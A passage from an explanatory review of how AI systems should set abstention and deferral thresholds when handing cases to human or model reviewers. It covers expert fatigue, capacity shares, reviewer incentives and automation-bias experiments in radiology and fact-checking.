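Mou and colleagues use learning to defer with no penalty for calling the expert, so the threshold is the expert's accuracy on that kind of case at that moment. They tested this with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real people labelling everyday images. Their main version raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points compared with a system that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the three people's actual answers, although with 200 answers per person the smallest gain could have been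 chance.

They also ran a chest X-ray test with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. The system's AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate diseased from healthy films (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.792 to about 0.836. However, they had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of this gain is a poor guide to what a real hospital would see.

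Most of the benefit on the everyday images came from knowing the time. Withholding all information about whether the expert had been right reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. A department that knows its staff's usual pattern could therefore get much of the gain from a timetable. Feedback helps more when someone has an unusually bad day, but it has the same weakness as in the queue model. A system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert can't tell when the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

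In their simulations, accuracy depends on the time, so taking an extra case does not make a reviewer less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) makes accuracy depend on workload instead. It cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical. Its method, FALCON, assumes that experts become more accurate as they warm up and less accurate as they tire. In one example curve for a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at about 95% after two or three cases, then falls to about 73% after 50 cases and 53% after 80.

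Whether fatigue comes from work or from the passage of time has a large effect on the threshold. With a fee of 5 and an error cost of 100, the expert's current accuracy would give a threshold of 0.90 at the peak and 0.68 after 50 cases. But if fatigue comes from work, every case deferred in the morning makes the expert slightly worse at all the later ones. Suppose the expert is going to take 80 cases anyway. Adding one more at any point in the day has the same total effect as adding it at the end, when the expert is right 53% of the time, so the threshold should be about 0.48 from the start. The system should therefore defer sparingly all day, rather than generously in the morning as it would if fatigue came from the passage of time.

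FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods at every coverage level on four image datasets, all with simulated experts. Good timing probably doesn't explain this. In the simulation, the chance that the expert is right depends only on how many cases they have taken, so an expert who takes 40 cases gets the same number right on average whichever 40 they are. At a fixed coverage, the best policy is therefore to defer the cases that the AI is most likely to get wrong, and FALCON's advantage probably comes from identifying those cases better. Timing would matter if tired people lost more accuracy on hard cases than on easy ones. Mou and colleagues mention this possibility, but Zhang and colleagues do not model it.

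### Fixed shares of the work

Some organisations decide in advance what share of the work each person or system gets. A hospital might give 90% of cases to an AI model and 10% to a doctor. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy under such a rule subtracts a penalty, called a "shadow price", from each agent's expected accuracy on a case, then gives the case to the agent with the highest result. The penalties are set so that each agent gets its planned share. If the doctor's penalty is 0.2 higher than the model's, the doctor gets only the cases on which they are expected to be at least 20 percentage points more accurate than the model.

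Nobody knows the right penalties at the start, so the system keeps a running tally for each party. With a 10% share, the doctor's tally rises by 0.9 for each case they receive and falls by 0.1 for each case they do not, to a minimum of zero. In the experiments, the system subtracted half the tally from the expected accuracy. A doctor whose tally was zero before receiving a case then has a penalty of 0.45, which returns to zero after nine cases go elsewhere.

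Wu and colleagues compared this method with random assignment at the same shares. The method made fewer errors for every kind of pair they tried, including a human paired with an image classifier. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, some delay helped. Assigning cases in batches of 100 gave slightly fewer errors than assigning them one at a time, because the system could compare cases before using up anyone's share. Very large batches did worse because the feedback came too late to be useful.

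Wu and colleagues assume that experts can be wrong and that the true answer becomes known after every case, whoever handled it, so the system can learn how often experts err. The fixed shares also guarantee that everyone keeps receiving cases. A policy that relied on its observed averages did about as well as one that deliberately explored, unlike the equivalent policy in the queue model. Reserving a small share of cases for experts, even when the system is confident, might therefore protect against selective feedback without taking much of their time.

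A fixed share may suit a steady bottleneck, such as limited laboratory capacity in Manila, but it works poorly when reviewers are sometimes unavailable. The tally counts cases assigned, whether or not anyone has dealt with them, so if the doctor is away for a week, the system will keep sending 10% of the cases with no one there to review them.

### Several agents and one busy person

An AI agent on a longer task may lack one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that rely on the same person for answers. Each agent can search old records, ask the person, or continue with parts of the task that do not need the answer. The paper notes that OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, can already adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight.

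Consider an agent that has asked its question and has no other work to do, while the person is busy. Another search is worthwhile when

s × (f + w/v) > c

Here s is the chance that the search succeeds, f is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, v is the chance that the person is free in any period, and c is the cost of the search. A successful search saves the person's time and an average wait of 1/v periods. Suppose f and w are 1, v is 0.5 and c is 0.1. The records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The agent should stop after five failed searches, or after seven if v is only 0.1. The change is small because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer.

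Having other work can make an agent ask sooner. If interrupting the person carries a penalty of 1 and one search settles whether the answer is in the records, an agent with no other work should search first when the chance of finding the answer is between 0.42 and 0.525. In the same range, an agent with one unit of other work should ask at once, because it can work while it waits. When the chance is 0.5, asking at once raises the probability that the person has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75. An agent's confidence is therefore not enough to decide whether it should ask.

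One agent's question can also delay the others. If two agents can do nothing until they get an answer, and the person is free half the time, the second agent waits two extra periods on average, the same delay that each waiting question added in the queue example. In 864 simulated batches of three or four tasks, a policy of always asking did 6.3% worse than the optimum when the person was always available, but 60.1% worse when they were free a quarter of the time. A policy that added a penalty to each question for the delay it caused other agents was within 0.07% of the optimum on average across all the batches.

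Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on purchasing agents that ran on gpt-6.1-sol, with a scripted human. When the human was rarely free and searches were expensive, penalizing delay cut questions from 4.0 to 3.0 per batch of four tasks. Costs were on average 11.2% lower than under a policy that ignored the other agents. The saving varied widely across the ten batches, mostly because of when the human was free.

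The model assumes that the person's answers and anything the agents find in the records are always correct. If the person is sometimes wrong, the brackets in the formula should also include each answer's expected loss from error, which justifies more searching if the records are reliable. Wang and colleagues also never let an agent act on a guess. Their thresholds determine when an agent should search or ask, but not when it is confident enough to proceed without the information. That is often the more important decision when the person is away.

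### A stronger model in place of a person

A stronger AI model can replace the human fallback. It does not get tired, but it costs more than the weaker model and still makes mistakes. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives when a weaker model should hand over partway through writing an answer. At the last step the threshold is 1 − e − h/L, the same as for a fallible human with no reviewer, where e is now the stronger model's error rate, h is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. If e is 0.1 and h/L is 0.15, the threshold is 0.75.

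The threshold for handing a case to a human can be much lower early in an answer than at the last step, because writing a little more takes little compute and gives more evidence about whether the answer will be right. In a simulation with 40 steps, the best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumped to 0.75. A simpler rule considered only two options, handing over now or finishing alone. Its threshold started at 0.83, and it handed over 68% of cases instead of 40%, with higher loss and lower accuracy (93.4% instead of 96.0%).

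These results depend on the weaker model's confidence being well calibrated. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing answers look like successful ones, accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated 37% of cases instead of 47%.

The simulation assumes that the stronger model is equally likely to be right on every case. This assumption did not hold when Shaikh ran two real models on 257 programming tasks. The weaker model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the stronger one 80.9%. But the stronger model solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks that the weaker one failed, compared with about 96% of the tasks that the weaker one solved.

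How much this changes the threshold depends on the penalty for a handover. If a handover counts as 0.15 of an error, using the two separate success rates instead of the overall 80.9% raises the threshold only from 0.66 to 0.68. If it counts as half an error, perhaps because the stronger model has a long queue, the same switch lowers the threshold from 0.31 to 0.10. An operator who relies on the helper's average accuracy will therefore defer far too often when the penalty is high.

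## When the system and its reviewer adjust to each other

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers' accuracy could vary with the hour or the length of the queue, but did not depend on the threshold. In practice, reviewers learn how often the system is wrong and adjust how they work. Moving the threshold may therefore also change the catch rate used to set it.

### An alarm and the person who answers it

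Sorkin and Woods analysed an early version of this problem in *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985). In cockpits, power plants and automated factories, an automatic monitor sounds an alarm when its readings look abnormal, and a human operator then examines the data and decides what to do. Designers usually chose the alarm setting that gave the monitor the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods modelled the monitor and the human as two imperfect observers whose evidence partly overlaps, and found that this setting is not the best for the pair.

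An invented example shows why. Suppose a plant has 10 faults in a year, and a missed fault costs 20. A monitor working alone shuts the plant down at every alarm, which costs 1 if the alarm is false. An operator who investigates alarms first, at 0.05 each, prevents all needless shutdowns. But the operator may stop responding to a monitor that is usually wrong. In the last column of the table, the operator investigates 95% of alarms under the strict setting, 90% under the middle one and 50% under the sensitive one.

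| Setting | Faults that set off the alarm | False alarms | Loss with no operator | Loss if the operator investigates every alarm | Loss if the operator tunes out false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7 | 10 | 70 | 61 | 68 |
| Middle | 9 | 60 | 80 | 23 | 41 |
| Sensitive | 10 | 390 | 390 | 20 | 110 |

The strict setting is best when the monitor works alone, the sensitive setting when its operator never loses attention, and the middle setting when its operator stops paying attention over time.

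The operator here is a fallback, because they see only the cases that set off the alarm. A sensitive setting corresponds to a high threshold, since the monitor treats a reading as normal only when that judgment is very likely to be right. Raising the threshold sends the fallback more cases, and if most of them are false alarms, the fallback may handle all of them less carefully.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite another result from Sorkin and Woods: a human working with an alerting system may outperform the human alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. Their own results were more favorable to false alarms. Student pilots did a steering task while watching a display of nearby aircraft, with alerts that were wrong for about a quarter of the aircraft. In one experiment the alerts missed 10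 conflicts and gave 10 false warnings, and in the other they missed 4 and gave 16. With more false warnings and fewer misses, the pilots complied with the alerts less, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Some loss of compliance can therefore be worth accepting to reduce misses.

People also tend to adjust too little. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that operators shift their own standard toward an aid's verdict, but by less than they should. An abstention threshold set for an ideal reviewer will therefore probably be wrong.

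### Two approvals or one

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising people who sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both evaluators approve it. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough. Evaluators in a hierarchy should each be more lenient than someone deciding alone, and evaluators in a polyarchy should each be stricter.

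Suppose half of all projects are good, and an evaluator working alone approves 84% of the good ones and 16% of the bad ones, and so is wrong 16% of the time. If a second, independent evaluator applying the same standard must also approve each project, the pair approves about 71% of the good ones and 3% of the bad ones, and is still wrong 16% of the time.

When a project needs approval from both evaluators, they can relax their standard so that each approves 94% of the good projects and 32% of the bad ones. Together they then approve 88% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones. The pair is wrong 11% of the time, while either evaluator alone would be wrong 19% of the time by the same standard. When one approval is enough, the evaluators reach the same 11% error rate by being strict, each approving 68% of the good projects and 6% of the bad ones.

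A system with a reviewer resembles a hierarchy, because an answer stands only if the system gives it and the reviewer approves it. When the system has a fallback, the arrangement resembles a polyarchy, because the user gets an answer if either the system or the fallback gives one. The system should therefore become stricter when it loses its reviewer and more lenient when it loses its fallback, as the cost formula also implied.

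Sah and Stiglitz's result implies that the human's standard should change too. A reviewer who rejects every answer they would not have given themselves will reject too many good ones. The comparison with project approval isn't exact, since a reviewer can often correct a bad answer, whereas a rejected project is lost. A second evaluator also helps only if the two make different mistakes, because the second approval changes nothing if they always misjudge the same projects.

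### Paying for a second opinion

In a hierarchy, both evaluators look at every case that could go ahead. The MIT engineers Jason Papastavrou and Michael Athans studied an arrangement in which the first evaluator chooses when to consult the second. Athans and Levis (1988) describe it in *Naval C3 Distributed Tactical Decisionmaking*. A primary decision-maker has uncertain evidence about, for example, whether a radar signal is a target. The primary can decide alone or consult a second decision-maker, who has separate evidence but can send back only a short message. The team tries to minimise its errors plus a penalty for consulting. In *Distributed detection with consulting sensors and communication cost*, Thomopoulos and Okello (1992) analysed the same arrangement for a pair of sensors.

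If the AI system is the primary, the consultant is much like a fallback, except that the system weighs the consultant's message against its own evidence and makes the final decision.

In *Designing an Organization in a Hypothesis Testing Framework*, Papastavrou, Pothiawala and Athans (1989) examined a simpler team, in which the consultant reports on every case. They concluded that each member's best decision rule depends on the other's and differs from the rule that member would use alone.

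The same is true of a radiologist who reads only the films that software has declined. Suppose missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the radiologist should report disease whenever its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. If 1% of all films show disease, the radiologist should report it on a film from the general list only if the film looks suspicious enough to raise the odds about tenfold. But if 30% of the declined films show disease, the radiologist should report it on any of those unless the film looks reassuring enough to cut the odds to less than a quarter of what they were. If the operator then raises the threshold, more healthy films will be declined, and the radiologist's standard should change again, which it can't do unless the radiologist knows where the threshold is.

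A team can gain from a second opinion with little communication. In Papastavrou and colleagues' numerical example, a yes/no message from the consultant improved performance by 17% over the primary working alone. Allowing a third message improved it by another 4%, and sharing all the evidence by 3% more. Letting a fallback reply "unsure" might therefore provide much of the benefit of a full discussion.

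*On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment*, by Papastavrou and Athans, shows that a two-member team sometimes makes fewer errors when the better member acts as consultant and the other makes the final decision. In their counterexample, with both possibilities equally likely, the team was wrong 20% of the time when the better member was the consultant and 21.25% when the better member decided. When one possibility was 2.5 times as likely as the other, the error rate was lower with the better member deciding, at 17.9% instead of 18.3%. These gaps are small, and Papastavrou and Athans still consider it sensible to give the final decision to the better member by default.

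All these models assume that everyone wants the same outcome and makes a full effort. Papastavrou and colleagues call their decision-makers "perfect decision robots". A human reviewer may have reasons to put in less effort.

### How a better system can let more errors through

Suppose checking an answer takes the reviewer 2 units of time and effort, and checking a wrong one brings an average gain worth 50 units, in credit earned or trouble avoided, after allowing for errors the check misses. The reviewer can't tell in advance which answers are wrong, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 2/50, or 4%, of answers are wrong.

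If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer checks every answer and catches 90% of the errors, so 1% of all answers are uncaught errors. If the developers reduce the error rate to 3.9%, the reviewer stops checking and all of the errors go uncaught. The system makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but its users receive nearly four times as many. Without review, the error rate must fall below 1% before users are better off than they were with the original system.

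Raising the threshold can have the same effect, because it removes the doubtful answers that made checking worthwhile. Suppose that out of every 100 cases, the system has a 99% chance of being right on 60, an 85% chance on 25 and a 60% chance on 15. An uncaught error costs 100, a caught one 10 and an abstention 8, as in the earlier worked example, and each check costs 2. The cost formula gives a threshold of 0.68 if the reviewer checks everything and 0.92 if the reviewer checks nothing. The average losses per case are:

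| | Reviewer checks every answer | Reviewer checks no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.68 (system answers 85 cases) | 3.73 | 5.55 |
| Threshold 0.92 (system answers 60 cases) | 4.51 | 3.80 |

The reviewer has a reason to check at the lower threshold, where 5.1% of the answers are wrong, but not at the higher one, where only 1% are. The lower threshold with a reviewer who checks is therefore stable, and so is the higher threshold with a reviewer who doesn't, because in both cases neither the operator nor the reviewer would gain by changing alone.

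The worst combination is a lenient system and a reviewer who isn't checking its answers. It can arise if the reviewer gets used to a strict system and stops checking, and an operator then lowers the threshold to 0.68, assuming the reviewer is still checking. The reviewer would start again after noticing that more answers were wrong, but would be slow to notice this without checking.

The operator can do better than either stable arrangement by showing the reviewer the system's confidence. The reviewer then checks the 25 doubtful answers, 15% of which are wrong, and leaves the other 60 alone. The average loss falls to 3.01. As before, this works only if the confidence is well calibrated.

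### Effort that has to come first

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask how reliable an organisation should want its AI system to be if its staff respond to the system in this way. In their model, an organisation has to pick one of several projects without knowing what they are worth. The AI finds the best project with probability E. A human can also learn what the projects are worth, with a probability e that depends on how much effort they make. When the AI has the final say, the organisation follows the AI if it has found the best project. If it hasn't, the organisation follows the human, provided the human has learned what the projects are worth.

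The human may prefer a different project, which is worth only a fraction α of the best one to the organisation. If the best project is worth 1, the organisation can expect

E + (1 − E) × e × α

The human's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing, so a more reliable AI gives the human less reason to work. In the simplest version of the model, the human's effort e equals 1 − E, where E is the AI's probability of success. The parameter α measures how closely the human's interests match the organisation's. If α is 0.8, the organisation gets 0.8 without any AI. An AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time reduces the human's effort to 0.625, and the organisation gets only about 0.69. The organisation benefits from the AI only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. If the human wants exactly what the organisation wants (α = 1), any imperfect AI leaves the organisation worse off.

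These figures are unusually unfavourable to AI because, in this version of the model, a human working alone always succeeds. Athey and colleagues also show that a better AI is always preferable if human effort responds weakly to it, or if the human's preferences are far enough from the organisation's. But they find that an organisation might sometimes rationally choose a less reliable AI than it could have. It might also give the human the final say, which increases the human's effort because they then get their own choice whenever they have done the work. In some cases it could gain from an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the human dislikes so much that they work harder to avoid them.

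In the basic model, the AI either finds the best project or finds nothing. It never gives a wrong answer, so a reviewer has no errors to catch. The human is a fallback, and E is the system's coverage. An operator who lowers the threshold to increase coverage may leave the human less prepared for the cases that remain.

The human in the model also must decide how much effort to make before learning whether the AI has found anything. A radiologist who opens a film after the software has declined it can give that film full attention, however many others the software has cleared. The model fits better where the effort has to come first, as in keeping up a rarely used skill or watching the road from the driver's seat. The safety driver was not watching the road before Uber's fatal crash in 2018. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey says the paper responds to the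 realisation that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

### Adding more reviewers

An operator who distrusts one reviewer might add a second. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against similar reasoning after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued that extra guards could reduce security in three ways:

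- **Common-mode error:** one failure can defeat the whole force, and each new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers.
- **Social shirking:** guards do less because they expect others to do the work.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected take greater risks.

Shirking follows from the reviewer's incentives. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and a first reviewer catches 90% of the errors, only about 1% of the answers that reach a second reviewer are wrong. This is below the 4% error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the second reviewer approves everything without checking. The first reviewer may also check less if they care only about the final outcome and expect the second to catch any errors they miss.

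Sagan's illustration of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, a force of two is 84% effective, a force of five is 56% effective, and a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this collapse depends on subtracting a fixed amount each time. If each additional guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force is about 92% effective with five guards and still 85% effective with ten. With a 5% reduction, the force's effectiveness rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of realistic size.

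Bunn points out that no public data show which curve is right, and that extra guards might even make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A reviewer with a queue too long to clear may give up for a similar reason, and adding a colleague might make the work seem worth doing again.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Adding guards could make security worse through common-mode error, and shirking wasted effort and aggravated that problem. Overcompensation did not cause the system to backfire. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, rejected the whole approach, arguing that redundancy has little relevance to nuclear security.

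Sagan's warning about shirking seems right for reviewers of AI answers, but it doesn't follow that a second reviewer is useless. The operator can give the two reviewers different answers to check, or different kinds of error to look for, so that neither can leave the work to the other. Overcompensation is harder to judge, because the cost formula recommends lowering the threshold when a reviewer arrives. Lowering it is overcompensation only if the reviewer catches fewer errors than the operator assumed.

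### Pay, planted errors and audits

The reviewer in the example stops checking too early because catching an error is worth less to the reviewer than to the organisation. Checking a wrong answer saves the organisation 81 on average, but brings the reviewer only 50. If the organisation also bears the cost of the reviewer's effort, it wants checks whenever more than about 2.5% of answers are wrong, while the reviewer wants to check only above 4%. Below 2.5%, review isn't worthwhile for either of them, and the operator should end review and set the threshold for an unreviewed system.

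One remedy is to pay the reviewer for each error caught. A total reward of 90 per catch, equal to the loss it prevents, would make the reviewer check exactly when the organisation wants. But a reviewer paid this way has a reason to "correct" answers that were already right. They also have a reason not to report a recurring fault, because the developers might fix it and end a source of income. Someone therefore has to verify at least a sample of the catches.

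The operator can also plant errors among the ordinary answers and reward the reviewer for finding them. Planted errors can measure the catch rate, as an earlier section explained. They can also raise it, because they keep checking worthwhile when real errors become rare. If 3.9% of the system's answers are wrong, planting slightly more than one error per thousand answers brings the total above 4%. If 2.5% are wrong, the operator has to plant about 15 per thousand. The reviewer will miss some planted errors, so the operator must remove those before they reach a user.

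Mock attacks on American nuclear sites are an example of this kind of test. Bunn considers them enormously valuable for finding weaknesses, but notes that the defenders know when a test is happening. Nobody is likely to shirk during an announced attack, so these tests reveal little about shirking on an ordinary day. Planted errors have to arrive unannounced and look like the system's real mistakes, or the reviewer will learn to find only the planted ones.

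Random audits penalize missed errors instead of rewarding catches. Suppose an auditor re-reads 5% of the answers that the reviewer passed, and the reviewer is penalized for each error the auditor finds. If 3.9% of the system's answers are wrong, a penalty of about 30 is enough to keep the reviewer checking. If 2.5% are wrong, the penalty has to be nearly 670. That would be hard to defend, because it would also fall on conscientious reviewers, who miss one error in ten. The auditor also has even less reason to look closely than the reviewer did, because a reviewer who checks carefully leaves very few errors to find. Auditing effort may be fairer, for example by checking whether the reviewer opened the patient's earlier films before signing.

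With these numbers, planted errors look like the best of the three remedies for a system that is already fairly accurate. They add little burden, and they don't require severe penalties or give the reviewer a stake in the system's faults. But the numbers are invented, and the result depends on whether the operator can produce convincing errors.

A radiologist might object that professionals check because it is their job and their name is on the report, whatever they expect to find. The example can include this sense of duty as a benefit the reviewer gets from every check, even when the answer is right. If the benefit is 1.5, the net burden of checking is only 0.5, so checking remains worthwhile until the error rate falls below 1%. If the benefit is 2 or more, the reviewer never stops checking.

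A strong enough sense of duty can therefore solve the problem, and duty probably does get most films opened. It is less certain to make reviewers look as closely at the thousandth correct answer as at the first, a question that the laboratory experiments on reviewers' effort address. An operator who relies on duty should still measure the catch rate again after every change to the system or its threshold, because reviewers were used to a different number of errors when the old rate was measured.

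## Experiments on how many errors human reviewers catch

Researchers know which answers are wrong in an experiment, unlike in ordinary work, so they can directly measure the share of errors a reviewer catches. Radiology suits this method well because doctors can reread old films whose findings experts have already settled.

### Wrong suggestions to doctors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

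When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists still gave the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. These are strict catch rates, because radiologists had to find the right category as well as reject the wrong one. The very experienced group had only five members. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

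Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions, probably explains many of these misses. But the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram they rated, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 they would have got wrong unaided.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels, once with AI and once without. The AI marked harmless features on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers stayed at 19, so the false marks did not sway them, but they were still suspicious in the other 11 readings. A reviewer with no automation bias can therefore have a catch rate well below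 100%.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) received cancer risk estimates produced with a language model. In patients with cancer, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose the right management for 96% of the cancers when the estimate was misleading and 88% when it was sound, a difference that may be due to chance.

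The wrong suggestions shown to the residents were probably less believable than those shown to the radiologists in the mammography experiment, since one rotation is unlikely to protect against errors better than 15 years of practice. A catch rate depends on the particular errors as well as the reviewer.

In the press release, Dratsch suggests three safeguards: showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations of a system's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to the system more when an answer is harder to verify, so making answers quicker to check may help more than explaining them.

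### Right answers that reviewers spoil

The radiologists in the mammography experiment also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions. The threshold formula leaves this out, since it counts the errors a reviewer catches but not the right answers a reviewer spoils. If f is the share of right answers spoiled, review raises accuracy only when q(1 − p) is greater than fp, which means

p < q/(q + f)

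For the very experienced radiologists, q is 0.455 and f is 0.177, so their review helps only if the system is right less than 72% of the time. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is 49%. The system's suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms (70%). At these rates, the very experienced group would raise accuracy to about 71%, and the inexperienced group would lower it to about 62%. The harm to patients would probably be smaller than these figures imply, because two neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to similar care.

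When a system is already accurate, a reviewer can make the results worse by wrongly changing only a small share of its right answers. If the system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer catches 45.5% of its errors, review lowers accuracy once the reviewer changes more than 2.4% of the right answers to wrong ones.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it can occur even when a reviewer checks every answer with full attention.

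Suppose a reviewer sees a batch in which half the answers are wrong, and catches 84% of the errors while wrongly overruling 16% of the right answers. If only 10% of answers were wrong, then in every 100 answers the same standard of evidence would catch about 8 errors and wrongly overrule about 14 right answers. A reviewer trying to minimize mistakes will therefore demand stronger evidence before overruling the system. If the evidence is normally distributed, the best standard catches only 46% of the errors when 10% of answers are wrong, and about 10% of them when 1% are wrong.

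The effect is smaller when missed errors do more harm, but it remains. If missing an error is ten times as bad as spoiling a right answer, the best catch rates are 98%, 85% and 44% at the same three error rates.

Raising the threshold gives the reviewer less incentive to check, and it can also lower the catch rate by making errors rarer among the answers the system still gives.

Experiments usually contain far more errors or disease than ordinary work does. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases from a Swedish hospital, whereas ordinary screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Tests with planted errors have the same weakness. A reviewer will probably catch more of 30 planted errors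 if the operator puts them all into one morning's work than if the operator spreads them over several weeks.

### Radiologists who see a probability

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw the output of an AI system, which gave probabilities instead of a single suggested answer. They judged each reading against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

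The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%.

The AI's probabilities helped when the AI was confident that disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain, and these effects offset each other in the average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same film.

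Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's reading would multiply the odds by four if it were independent of the radiologist's. With an independent reading, the correct estimate would be 50%, but a radiologist with these weights goes up only to about 30%. If the AI has instead detected the same shadow that the radiologist already considered, the estimate should stay at 20%, and the same 30% is too high.

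This helps reconcile the X-ray results with the mammography experiment, because radiologists can give a tool too little weight on average and still make particular errors by following it. Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good language model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone.

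Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each film for signs of airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, if a human reading costs $10. When a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. When a miss is very costly, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. On this evidence, a department short of radiologists would do better to have them form their own opinion on cases the AI doesn't decide than to have them review the AI's opinion. The analysis considers one finding at a time and treats the specialists' consensus as the truth.

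### Automating, delegating or advising

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the same choice on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct judgment.

The participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.3%. They did better than the model where its confidence was low, with 62% accuracy on statements it rated as 50% likely to be true. But when the model's confidence in its answer was above about two-thirds, they would have been more accurate if they had copied it. They also spent less time on these statements, with about 40% less time on those the model rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

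The best policy was therefore to let GPT-4o decide when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and to give people the rest. These cut-offs are abstention thresholds measured from behaviour: the model answers "false" when it is at least 67% likely to be right and "true" when it is at least 69% likely to be right. The cost formula gives the same result. Because the experiment counted all errors equally and did not count human time as a cost, the threshold equals the fallback's accuracy on the borderline cases.

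A second stage, with new participants, compared five policies.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

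Most of the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI and people. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The division also cut average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20 or less.

The participants' main weakness was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1. The radiologists' main weakness was distrust of the AI. One possible reason for the difference is that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. If so, telling reviewers how accurate the system is might help radiologists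 more than volunteers.

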